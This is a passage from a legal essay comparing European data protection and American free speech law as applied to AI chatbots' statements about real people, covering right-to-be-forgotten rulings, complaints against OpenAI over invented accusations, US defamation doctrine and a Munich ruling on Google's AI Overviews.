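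The same court applied this reasoning to the internet in *Right to be Forgotten I* (2019). A man had shot two people dead aboard a yacht in 1981, received a life sentence and left prison in 2002. *Der Spiegel* had named him in its reports of 1982 and 1983, and anyone who searched for his name could find them in the magazine's free online archive. The Federal Court of Justice had ruled for the magazine, but the Constitutional Court overturned that judgment because it gave too little weight to the passage of time and the effect of name searches.

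The judges held that people have no right to decide alone what others remember about them. A publisher may put its old reports online unaltered and need not check them on its own initiative. If the person concerned complains, the publisher may have to compromise, for example by keeping the article available but preventing searches for the person's name from finding it. In a distinction similar to Post's, the court decided the case under the part of the personality right that deals with public statements and reserved informational self-determination mainly for opaque uses of data by others.

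In *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that Belgian courts had not violated a publisher's freedom of expression by ordering him to replace a doctor's name with an X in the online version of an old article. The Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* had reported in 1994 that the doctor caused a fatal car accident while drunk. A court convicted him in 2000, and he obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. Two years later the newspaper put its archive online, and the article appeared in searches for his name.

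The Court weighed the nature of the archived information, the time since the events and since publication, whether the information was still of interest, how well known the doctor was, the harm to him, how easily people could find the article, and the order's effect on the press. The doctor was a private individual, the accident had drawn little attention, and the original article remained unchanged in print. Five judges dissented, and their worry is understandable, because a newspaper that expects such requests may start altering its own archives.

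In all these cases except *Lebach*, which concerned a new film, the judges looked for a way to weaken the connection between a name and an old fact while keeping the record, so a researcher can still read about the yacht murders.

### Whether a chatbot can claim the journalism exemption

If a chatbot counted as journalism, national exemptions under Article 85 could free it from much of this. The Court of Justice reads the term broadly. It held in the Finnish tax case in 2008 that an activity can be journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium. In 2019 it accepted that a private individual who posted a video of police officers might qualify. The exemption in the old directive covered only processing "solely" for journalistic purposes, and the GDPR has dropped that word.

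Still, an AI company would have a weak claim to the journalism exemption for ordinary answers. In *Google Spain*, the Court thought that a search engine, unlike a newspaper, did not appear to qualify. The Finnish courts applied the broad definition of journalism and nevertheless concluded that the wholesale publication of tax data fell outside it. A chatbot answers one user at a time, usually without an editor who has decided that the public should know something. The exemption also depends on national law, and German state law reserves it largely for media organizations.

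A reporter who uses a model to research an article has a better claim to the journalism exemption, but that claim may not cover the AI company's own work. The company's more promising argument is Article 17's exception for freedom of expression and information, which is not limited to journalists. That exception calls for the kind of balancing in *GC and Others*, so the company would still have to distinguish between a government minister and a private citizen.

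### Removing a fact from a model

A database keeps a person's date of birth in a particular field, where an employee can change or delete it, but a language model has no such field. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, each of which affects answers on many subjects, and what the model can write about a person depends on many weights together. Regulators disagree about whether these weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, so people's rights apply only to what goes into and comes out of the system. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the view that the answer depends on the model, and in particular on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

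The certain way to remove a document's influence on a model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Retraining would not even help with many fabricated claims, such as a murder accusation that appears in no training document, because there is no document to remove.

Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning", further training that makes a model less likely to produce certain information while trying to preserve everything else. However, the information often survives. In work presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after compressing their weights to a lower precision, a routine way to make them cheaper to run. When the unlearning methods were designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose before the weights were compressed, and 83 percent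 afterward. Also in 2025, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues restored supposedly forgotten material by training models on a small amount of loosely related text.

These unlearning failures matter most for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. ChatGPT users cannot compress or retrain the model, so imperfect unlearning may still keep a fact out of nearly every answer. Whether the law would count that as "erasure" is a separate question.

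An output filter is faster and more dependable, but it can remove much else along with the error, as the filter on Brian Hood's name did. It also blocks the false answer without supplying the true one that a person invoking Article 16 wants, and the company has to keep a list of the names it must suppress. Web search can do better where accurate pages exist, because the model then has current text to work from. But it can also bring back a conviction that a search engine has removed from its results, unless the company's search provider respects the same request.

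### The complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, has made accuracy its main argument. It announced its first complaint, to the Austrian authority, in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A wrong birthday hardly damages anyone's honor, so the case tests data protection alone. The Irish authority took over the complaint and had not decided it by late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

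In the second, much graver case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received 21 years in prison. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge, but the story included his real hometown, the right number of sons and roughly the right age gap between them. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) asked for an order to delete the output and adjust the model, a temporary restriction on the use of Holmen's data, and a fine.

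OpenAI warns users that its answers may be wrong. In 2024, a task force of European authorities took the preliminary view that such warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. That seems right here, because readers have little reason to doubt a story this specific. But Article 5 also refers to reasonable steps, so a single false answer may not prove a violation. The authority would have to look at what OpenAI could have done beforehand and what it did after Holmen wrote to the company. According to noyb, OpenAI sent a template reply.

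Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. They tie this to whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that approach, Holmen has a strong case because the answer about him was presented as biography. An obviously absurd story written at a user's request might fall outside the GDPR.

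ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it gained web search, which noyb credits for the change. This protects Holmen in practice, but it is unclear whether the model could still produce the accusation without searching. His complaint moved to Ireland, where, according to noyb, it was still pending about twenty months after filing.

### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted sooner, temporarily banning ChatGPT's handling of data about people in Italy in March 2023. In a decision dated November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data, had informed people poorly, had no system to check users' ages and had failed to report a data breach. The fine did not cover false statements about people,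 so even a successful fine would have left Holmen's question open.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken these rules. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision.

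*Establish, Then Escape?* criticizes this reasoning. If Ireland has no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there, no authority may be able to punish violations from ChatGPT's launch. A company under investigation in several countries could also end all the proceedings by opening an Irish office. The judgment does not settle whether Ireland would lack power over the earlier conduct, but the risk is real. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed no further step as of late November 2026, though this does not rule out an appeal.

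According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final decision by any European authority on ChatGPT's launch period. The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check.

The rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, including a new Article 88c on using personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. In September 2026 the member states' governments were negotiating the proposal in the Council. noyb's *AI* attacks a leaked draft by the Council's Irish presidency, which noyb, a campaign group, reads as making almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default. The European Parliament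 also has to agree. The Commission's proposal left the rights to correction and erasure in place, but it would make it harder for people to demand erasure on the ground that a company had no right to use their data in the first place.

### An old conviction

A user might ask an AI model about a named private person who was convicted of a crime twenty years ago. Under European law, the model usually should not bring up the conviction in response to a general question about the person, though the law does not forbid all mention of it. Defamation law is little help to the person because the report of the conviction is true. But Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of criminal data, and the decisions on search results and archives favor a private person who has served the sentence and has done nothing since to revive the public's interest.

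The answer changes if the person now seeks public office, if the crime was exceptionally grave and people still debate it, or if it bears on the person's present public role. It also depends on the question, since a user who asks about the crime itself can get a full account, usually without the name. A parent hiring a babysitter has a serious reason to ask, but European countries deal with that mainly through official criminal records, with rules on who may see them and for how long. A model working from an old newspaper report may miss a successful appeal or have found somebody else with the same name.

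The safest course for a developer is to leave the conviction out of the model's answers by default instead of waiting for a complaint. No court has yet confirmed that the law requires this of models, and a search engine would have to act only on request.

### A compiled profile

The judges in *Google Spain* worried that searching for a person's name gives any user a structured overview of that person's life, made of pieces that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. A model asked for everything about a named private person does this more thoroughly. It reads the pages, discards those about other people with the same name, and combines an employer, a street, a weekly running route and a child's school into one account.

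Data protection law can apply even when every page was public, as the Finnish companies found. The GDPR counts combining data as processing, so the AI company needs a justification for combining the data as well as for processing each piece. The user may be exempt because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, but the exemption does not cover a company that provides the means of processing the data.

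Legitimate interests could justify answering a narrower request. Someone about to hire an electrician has good reason to ask whether the person holds a license and has published reviews, and the model can answer without giving a home address. When a user asks for "everything there is", the company has no stated purpose by which to judge what information is necessary. The child whose school is in the photograph also has interests, which the GDPR protects with particular care. Under European law, a model should ask what the user needs to know and answer that, leaving out the street, the running route and the school.

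## Protection of speech about people in United States law

In the United States, anyone can usually write a profile of another person without the justification that European law requires of a company. American law presumes that speakers are free to speak, so the person discussed has to show why the speaker should pay damages or stop. Such claims rarely succeed if the statement is true, and those brought by public figures often fail even if it is false.

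### Why American judges protect so much speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states. The Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) explains the modern law partly through the dispute over the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government. Defendants could plead truth, and juries decided the law as well as the facts, but Jefferson and Madison still condemned the Act as unconstitutional. Madison argued that in a republic the people may censure the government, not the other way round. Jefferson pardoned the offenders as president, and Congress later repaid fines. The episode suggests that a truth defense does not make it safe to punish critics, because someone in authority still decides what is true.

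People make mistakes when they argue about public affairs. If critics had to guarantee every fact, some would withhold true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. The Supreme Court therefore protects some false statements to give true ones "breathing space".

Finally, the public has an interest in hearing what speakers say. The Court quoted a 1942 opinion in which Judge Edgerton wrote that protecting the public requires information as well as discussion. This reason applies most easily to AI models, because readers can benefit from a true answer whoever or whatever wrote it.

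These protections limit only the government, including its courts. The Supreme Court held that a state uses its power when its courts award damages, rejecting the Alabama courts' view that a libel suit between private parties fell outside the Constitution. A company that makes its own model more cautious uses no state power, so the First Amendment does not forbid this.

### False statements of fact

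In March 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. placed a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* about the treatment of Black students in the South. It contained several errors. Police had arrested King four times, not seven, and nobody had padlocked a college dining hall in Montgomery, Alabama, to starve the students. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised Montgomery's police, was never mentioned in the advertisement, but he sued the newspaper and four Black ministers whose names appeared in it. Only about 35 of the day's 650,000 copies went to Montgomery County. Under Alabama law, the defendants lost unless they could prove their statements true in every detail. A jury awarded Sullivan the $500,000 he had asked for.

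The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. Carelessness is not enough to prove it, so the *Times* was not liable for failing to check the advertisement against articles in its own files that contradicted it. Later decisions required clear and convincing proof that the speaker was highly aware that the statement was probably false, and extended the rule from officials to public figures. Courts hearing lawsuits over model output have to decide whose awareness counts when no person wrote the sentence, and whether Section 230, a statute that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, applies.

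The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) set the rule for people who are not famous. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had murdered. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Its editor made no effort to verify the charges. The justices distinguished several classes of people:

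- Public officials hold government office.
- All-purpose public figures have such fame, power or influence that they count as public in every part of their lives.
- Limited-purpose public figures have thrust themselves into a particular controversy to influence its outcome, and count as public only for that controversy.
- Private persons are everyone else. The Court thought that people hardly ever become public figures involuntarily.

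Gertz was a private person, even though he was well known in some circles and had served on city committees. When a private person sues for defamation, each state may choose its own standard of fault, usually negligence, but may not hold publishers liable without fault. To win punitive damages, or damages without proof of harm, a private person still had to show actual malice. Gertz proved this at a second trial and won $400,000.

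The Supreme Court reasoned that officials and public figures have accepted the risk of attention and can usually get their reply heard, though it conceded that a reply rarely undoes the harm of a lie. The argument about replies is weaker for a chatbot, because a senator can answer a newspaper article but will probably never learn what a model told one user in private.

*Gertz* also shows that American judges care about dignity. The opinion quotes Justice Stewart's view that protecting a good name reflects "the essential dignity and worth of every human being". American and European judges differ more over method. The justices declined to weigh reputation against speech afresh in every case because the results would be unpredictable. They also refused to make the level of protection depend solely on whether a story was of general interest, since judges would then have to decide what citizens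 need to know. The European Court of Human Rights gives the most weight to whether a story is of general interest. A developer could turn the American classes into instructions more easily than the European court's list of factors, but a model would still have to work out whether a question concerned the controversy that made someone a public figure.

The topic of a statement does matter under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had linked Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of beer and snack stores, to organized crime. Pennsylvania law presumed the accusation false unless the newspaper proved it true. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a private person who sues a media company over speech of public concern must prove falsity as well as fault. Any rule will sometimes produce the wrong result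 when the evidence is inconclusive, and the majority preferred letting some falsehoods go unpunished to deterring true speech. Section 186 of the German Criminal Code puts the risk of inconclusive evidence on the speaker. The SPEECH Act of 2010 generally stops US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

American law protects private gossip much less than political debate. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court let the firm keep punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the report concerned no public issue. An AI model that tells one user a false story about a neighbor is more like that agency than like a newspaper reporting on public affairs.

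### Opinion and ridicule

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newspaper column suggesting that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl. The newspaper wanted a separate constitutional privilege for opinion, but the Court refused because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". A statement on a matter of public concern can lead to liability, at least when the defendant is a media company, only if it states or implies a factual claim that could be proved false. Accusing a mayor of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin therefore cannot lead to liability. The Court also kept its existing protection for exaggeration. It had earlier protected a report that people had called a developer's tough bargaining "blackmail", since no reader would have thought he had committed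 the crime.

Some lawyers feared that *Milkovich* would expose critics to many more suits. Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.*, cites a later assessment by Len Niehoff and Ashley Messenger that most courts kept reaching the same results, with defendants pleading "rhetorical hyperbole" instead of "opinion". German judges may weigh even an opinion against the other person's honor, but American judges generally do not once they have found that a statement on a public matter implies no false fact.

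The difference is clearest with ridicule. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could take the story as fact, but awarded him a total of $200,000 for emotional distress, according to teaching materials from Princeton University. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for a hurtful parody without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court reasoned that punishing speech for being "outrageous" would let jurors act on their tastes or their dislike of the speaker.

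Under this rule, Erdoğan would almost certainly have lost his civil case against Böhmermann, since Falwell lost his over sexual insults that were hardly political. The rule means judges do not have to edit satire line by line, but it gives public figures no remedy for humiliation that adds nothing to an argument about their conduct.

### Calls to reconsider *Sullivan*

Two justices want the Court to reconsider the actual malice rule. In 2019 Clarence Thomas wrote that *Sullivan* had no basis in the Constitution's original meaning, and that the states had long protected the reputations of public figures. Neil Gorsuch also called for reconsideration in 2021, when he and Thomas each dissented from the Court's refusal to hear a suit by Shkëlzen Berisha, the son of a former Albanian prime minister, over a book about arms dealing.

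Gorsuch's argument is more practical. In 1964 there were fairly few publishers, and they employed editors and fact-checkers whom the Court could expect to catch many errors. Now anyone can publish to millions, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that someone who checks nothing was aware a statement was probably false. Social media can also turn an ordinary person into a limited-purpose public figure overnight. This is a serious objection, and it is stronger for a machine that can produce accusations without any check. But a rule that punished honest mistakes would also hurt local newspapers and individual critics, who can least afford to defend a lawsuit.

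The Court has not agreed to reconsider *Sullivan*. It rejected further requests in 2022 and 2023, and in March 2025 it declined to hear the casino developer Steve Wynn's request to overrule the decision, with no justice publicly dissenting. Four of the nine justices must agree before the Court takes a case. Even if the Court overruled *Sullivan*, states could keep similar protections in their own law.

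### True statements about private life

American law has its own claim against true but intrusive statements. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to decide how much other people learn of one's thoughts and feelings, with an exception for matters of public interest. By 1971, when the California Supreme Court decided *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc.*, at least 36 states had recognized a right to privacy. The legal scholar William Prosser had already sorted the cases into four wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, using their name or likeness for gain, presenting them in a false light, and publicizing private facts.

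A claim over private facts comes closest to the continental protection of private life. The claimant must show that the defendant gave publicity to a private matter, that this would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the public had no legitimate concern with it. Publicity means reaching the public at large. Telling one person or even a small group does not count, according to a comment in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Harvard University's *Privacy Torts* reproduces. A model's answer to one user would therefore not normally qualify. If the model gave thousands of users the same answer, a claimant could argue that the company had given the fact publicity.

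Oliver Sipple's case shows how readily courts find that a fact is public. On September 22, 1975, Sipple, a former marine, struck or grabbed the arm of Sara Jane Moore as she was about to shoot President Gerald Ford in San Francisco. Two days later, a column in the *San Francisco Chronicle* linked him to a bar he favored and to Harvey Milk, a gay politician who said he was proud of Sipple. Other newspapers then described Sipple as a prominent member of the city's gay community. His parents and siblings learned from the press that he was gay and, according to his complaint, abandoned him.

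In *Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co.* (1984), the California Court of Appeal held that Sipple could not take his privacy claim to a jury. Hundreds of people in several cities already knew that he was gay. He had marched in parades, gay magazines had printed his name, and he said he would have answered honestly if anyone had asked. The judges also found the story newsworthy because it challenged the stereotype of gay men as timid, and because some people suspected that President Ford had been slow to thank Sipple out of prejudice. Sipple argued that he had not meant to become a public figure by saving the president's life, but the judges said that people can become news without seeking publicity, and that the press may then report some facts about them that would otherwise be private.

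A European court would probably have given more weight to the difference between Sipple's friends in a gay bar and his family, who did not know he was gay. In the tradition of the Dumas case, a person can let one group see something without releasing it to everyone. The GDPR also gives special protection to information about sexual orientation. Still, Sipple might not have won in Europe, since a president's possible prejudice is a matter of general interest. A judge would have had to ask whether the newspapers could discuss that prejudice without identifying Sipple as gay. It would have been difficult for them to do so, because the question was how Ford had treated this particular man.

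The Constitution limits the privacy claim further. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a court had let a Georgia reporter read an indictment, and he broadcast the name of the victim, a 17-year-old who had died during a rape. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the accurate publication of information from court records open to the public. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), police had mistakenly given a newspaper the name of a living rape victim, who won $100,000 at trial after the paper printed it. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that if a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The justices thought that the government should guard its files better instead of punishing those who repeat what it releases, but they declined to hold that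 publishing true information is always protected.

### How California stopped protecting old offenders

California once took a view much like Germany's. In 1956 Marvin Briscoe and another man hijacked a truck in Kentucky and fought a gun battle with the police. Eleven years later, after he had built a respectable life, *Reader's Digest* named him in an article on hijacking without saying when the crime took place. His 11-year-old daughter and his friends, who had not known about the crime, turned away from him.

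In *Briscoe*, the judges unanimously let Briscoe sue the magazine that had named him. They accepted that the magazine could describe the crime but thought that naming the offender after so long usually serves only curiosity, and that exposure makes it harder for offenders to return to society. To win, Briscoe would still have had to prove that the magazine had recklessly disregarded how offensive the disclosure was. Two years later, German judges stopped the film about the Lebach murders on grounds very similar to those in *Briscoe*.

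The California Supreme Court largely abandoned that position in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Steve Gates had pleaded guilty in 1992 to being an accessory after the fact to a contract killing, and served a prison term. In 2001, a television documentary told the story and showed his photograph. By then he had lived an obscure and lawful life for years, and a court had granted him a certificate of rehabilitation. The judges held that *Cox* barred his privacy claim because the facts and the photograph came from public court records. They found nothing in the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions that ended this protection as the information aged.

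The Belgian doctor in *Hurbain* had also been formally rehabilitated, and he got his name removed from an online archive. The two courts disagreed mainly about whether the state may promote rehabilitation by restricting what others say, and less about whether rehabilitation is valuable. *Gates* leaves room for some privacy claims. The judges did not decide how the law treats information from sealed records or from outside the court file, and they noted the Restatement's warning that revealing where a person lives now "raises quite a different problem".

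### Four requests under American law

The answers below concern what the law generally lets a speaker say.

| Request | May the speaker answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An old conviction | Yes, if the account is accurate | Under *Gates*, the age of a public court record does not reduce the right to report it. |
| A politician's illness | Yes, with true information, especially if it bears on the office | *Gertz* recognizes a public interest in anything that might affect an official's fitness. |
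| An insulting poem | Yes, even if it is sexual and cruel | *Falwell* protects ridicule of public figures that no reasonable reader would take as fact. |
| A compiled profile | Usually, but less clearly for a current address or a child's school | The pages are already public, and American law has no general rule against combining them. |

How far the law protects speech about a person's illness depends heavily on that person's public role. In *Kapellas v. Kofman* (1969), which concerned a candidate for a city council, the California Supreme Court accepted greater intrusion into private life when the public interest is substantial, especially for someone who has chosen to enter public life. A private patient can have a stronger privacy claim, and in 1942 Missouri's highest court upheld one against *Time* magazine, which had named and pictured a woman in a story about her rare eating disorder.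 If a model guesses wrongly that a senator has dementia, the senator has to prove actual malice, so US law discourages the guess less than European data protection law does.

The American economy already relies on compiled profiles of people. Whitman reports that Europeans are angry to learn that American merchants can see the full credit history of customers who have never defaulted. In France, lenders could see only a list of people who had failed to pay. He compares American privacy to the walls of a house, with protection weakening as a person moves away from home. On that view, a person's running route through public streets receives little protection, even though a stranger who learns it could wait for them there.

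### American rules that favor the person discussed

The US Supreme Court has recognized the harm in combining scattered records. In 1989 it held that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal record from journalists, even though many of the entries were public somewhere. The justices saw a great difference between files that someone could find by searching courthouses across the country and a summary held in one place. The Court was interpreting the federal law on access to government records and did not restrict what private parties may compile. Its reasoning still supports a company's choice to keep its model from removing the protection people have when information about them is hard to find.

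The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates businesses that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords. It requires these businesses to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and gives people a right to dispute errors. An AI product sold for screening tenants could come under the Act, but a landlord's use of a general chatbot probably would not be enough to bring the chatbot under it.

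California's Delete Act of 2023 covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Californians can send one deletion request through a state website, which opened in January 2026, instead of writing to each broker. The law required brokers to start processing these requests on August 1, 2026, and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. This resembles the European right to erasure, but brokers may keep much information that is lawfully public, including government records. A person who uses the website may therefore still appear in a profile that a model builds from public web pages.

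The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers only images, so it would not apply to an equally degrading written answer from an AI model. Congress has accepted that some exposure justifies quick removal without a prior court judgment, even though platforms may also remove lawful pictures to avoid penalties.

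### Whether privacy means silencing other people

Eugene Volokh, an American free speech scholar, made the best-known case against a general right to data privacy in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000). He argues that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. That is a good description of a ban on publishing someone's address but a poor one of data security rules. The Supreme Court moved toward Volokh's view in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

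Volokh argues that speech about private people deserves protection even if it has nothing to do with politics, because it helps listeners decide whom to trust. This argument is persuasive when someone is checking a landlord or a babysitter, but less so when a user wants to know everything about a former girlfriend, because information that helps people avoid danger can also be used to find a victim.

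He also finds no existing exception to free speech that would justify a broad privacy right. A promise to keep a secret can bind the person who made it, but not a stranger. Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. The weaker protection for commercial speech applies mainly to advertising. If it applied to everything a company sells, newspapers would have weaker protection too.

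Volokh's last step is to warn that if judges create a new exception because disclosure hurts someone's dignity or feelings, legislators will use the same reason to restrict other speech that hurts. Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) offers a reply, though its subject is attacks on groups, not personal data. Waldron distinguishes feelings from dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an equal member of society and the assurance that others will treat them as one. A law can protect that standing without protecting anyone from offense. This distinction makes a dignity exception narrower than Volokh fears, but Waldron uses it to defend laws against hate speech, which are the kind of extension Volokh warns about. The distinction also fits Briscoe's case poorly, because an accurate report of a crime can destroy someone's reputation without denying that they are an equal.

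Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Fight for Privacy* (2022) that people need control over intimate information to form relationships and express themselves. Victims of exposure, many of them women, often close their accounts and withdraw from public discussion, so a law that stops one person from publishing can let another keep speaking. Her argument is strongest for intimate images. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing them without consent, and Volokh himself has argued that a narrow ban can be constitutional. Citron's reasoning could also cover a profile that shows a stalker where someone runs each week, but it gives much less support to a politician who wants to hide an illness.

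Volokh objects to government coercion, and a developer coerces nobody when its model refuses to give out a stranger's running route. But his point about trust is still a reason not to refuse too much. A woman about to rent a room in a stranger's house may need to know that he was convicted of assault, whether a law or a company's default keeps that information from her.

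## Whether a model's statement counts as speech, and who answers for it

Both legal traditions developed their rules for people who choose their own words. When an AI model falsely says that someone committed a crime, nobody at the company meant to accuse that person, and usually nobody there knows that the accusation exists. Judges therefore have to decide whether the reasons for protecting speech still apply, and whether the company is liable for a sentence that no employee wrote.

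### Whose speech a model's answer might be

Eugene Volokh, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect what models write. They relied on the rights of the people who make and use the software, and did not claim that it has rights of its own. A company's choices shape its model's answers, and users have a right to receive information and to write things of their own with a model's help. They thought the users' rights probably mattered more.

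The company's choices are a good reason to protect some of its model's answers. If OpenAI decides that its model should write satire about politicians, a ban on that satire overrides a decision people at the company made. This reason doesn't apply to the model's statement that Brian Hood had gone to prison, because nobody at OpenAI decided to tell users that.

The right to receive information does not depend on who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would have received the mail, so it did not matter whether foreign governments had any. On this reasoning, a user could have a right to receive a true answer about a senator's illness even though no human wrote it.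 The argument gives little direct support for protecting a model's false claim that a mayor committed a crime, because nobody benefits from believing it.

A model's false claim that someone committed a crime gets some indirect protection from the concern in *Sullivan* that fear of liability also deters true statements. That concern may apply even more strongly to an AI company than to a newspaper, because an editor who has spent months on a story wants to print it, while an AI company loses almost nothing if its model won't discuss one particular person. Even a small legal risk can therefore be enough for the company to block discussion of that person, as OpenAI's filter on Hood's name suggests.

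The main objection to protecting a model's opinion as speech is that nobody holds it. In *Lüth*, the German Constitutional Court called free expression the most direct expression of the human personality in society, and that reason does not apply when software generates the words. But the Court also valued free speech because democracy depends on argument, and readers can use an argument whatever its origin. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for reducing the protection of machine-made opinions than for removing it.

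In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American judge faced the question of whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and alleged that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, her lawyers replied that speech requires an intention to convey something and that language models have no intentions in the human sense. They also cited an appeals court's remark that a supposedly talking cat was not a person with constitutional rights. The company answered that the remark, three sentences in a humorous footnote, did not address the rights of listeners.

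In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to other people on social media, but had not explained why their output was expressive in the same way. Conway also drew on a 2024 concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

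*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the American free speech group FIRE, objected that Conway had overlooked several groups of people whose rights were at stake, and warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticized the decision. However, the legal scholar Eric Goldman stressed the decision's words "at this stage" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), and the case settled before an appeals court could rule. The decision is weak evidence of how judges will treat answers about real people, since it concerned fictional characters and product design.

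If American courts held that a model's output is not speech, the people it discusses would have much stronger claims against AI companies. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so without that protection each state could make the companies liable for careless errors about senators, or even for all errors. Companies therefore have good reason to claim that their models' answers are speech. But Goldman noted that the defendants in *Garcia* were not the listeners, and that if they weren't claiming to be the publisher either, their First Amendment role was unclear. A company that claims its model's answers as its own speech will find it hard to deny responsibility for the false ones.

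### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held that Google is responsible for the content of its AI Overviews, the summaries that its model writes and displays with search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The plaintiffs were a publishing house with an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and a related company that publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

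When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", which means scam. In January 2026 the resulting overview began with "Ja" (yes) and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It set out the features of the alleged scam, linked the publishers to other companies, and advised customers what to do. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with those companies. One of the overview's listed sources, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

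On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. A search eight days after the first demand still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

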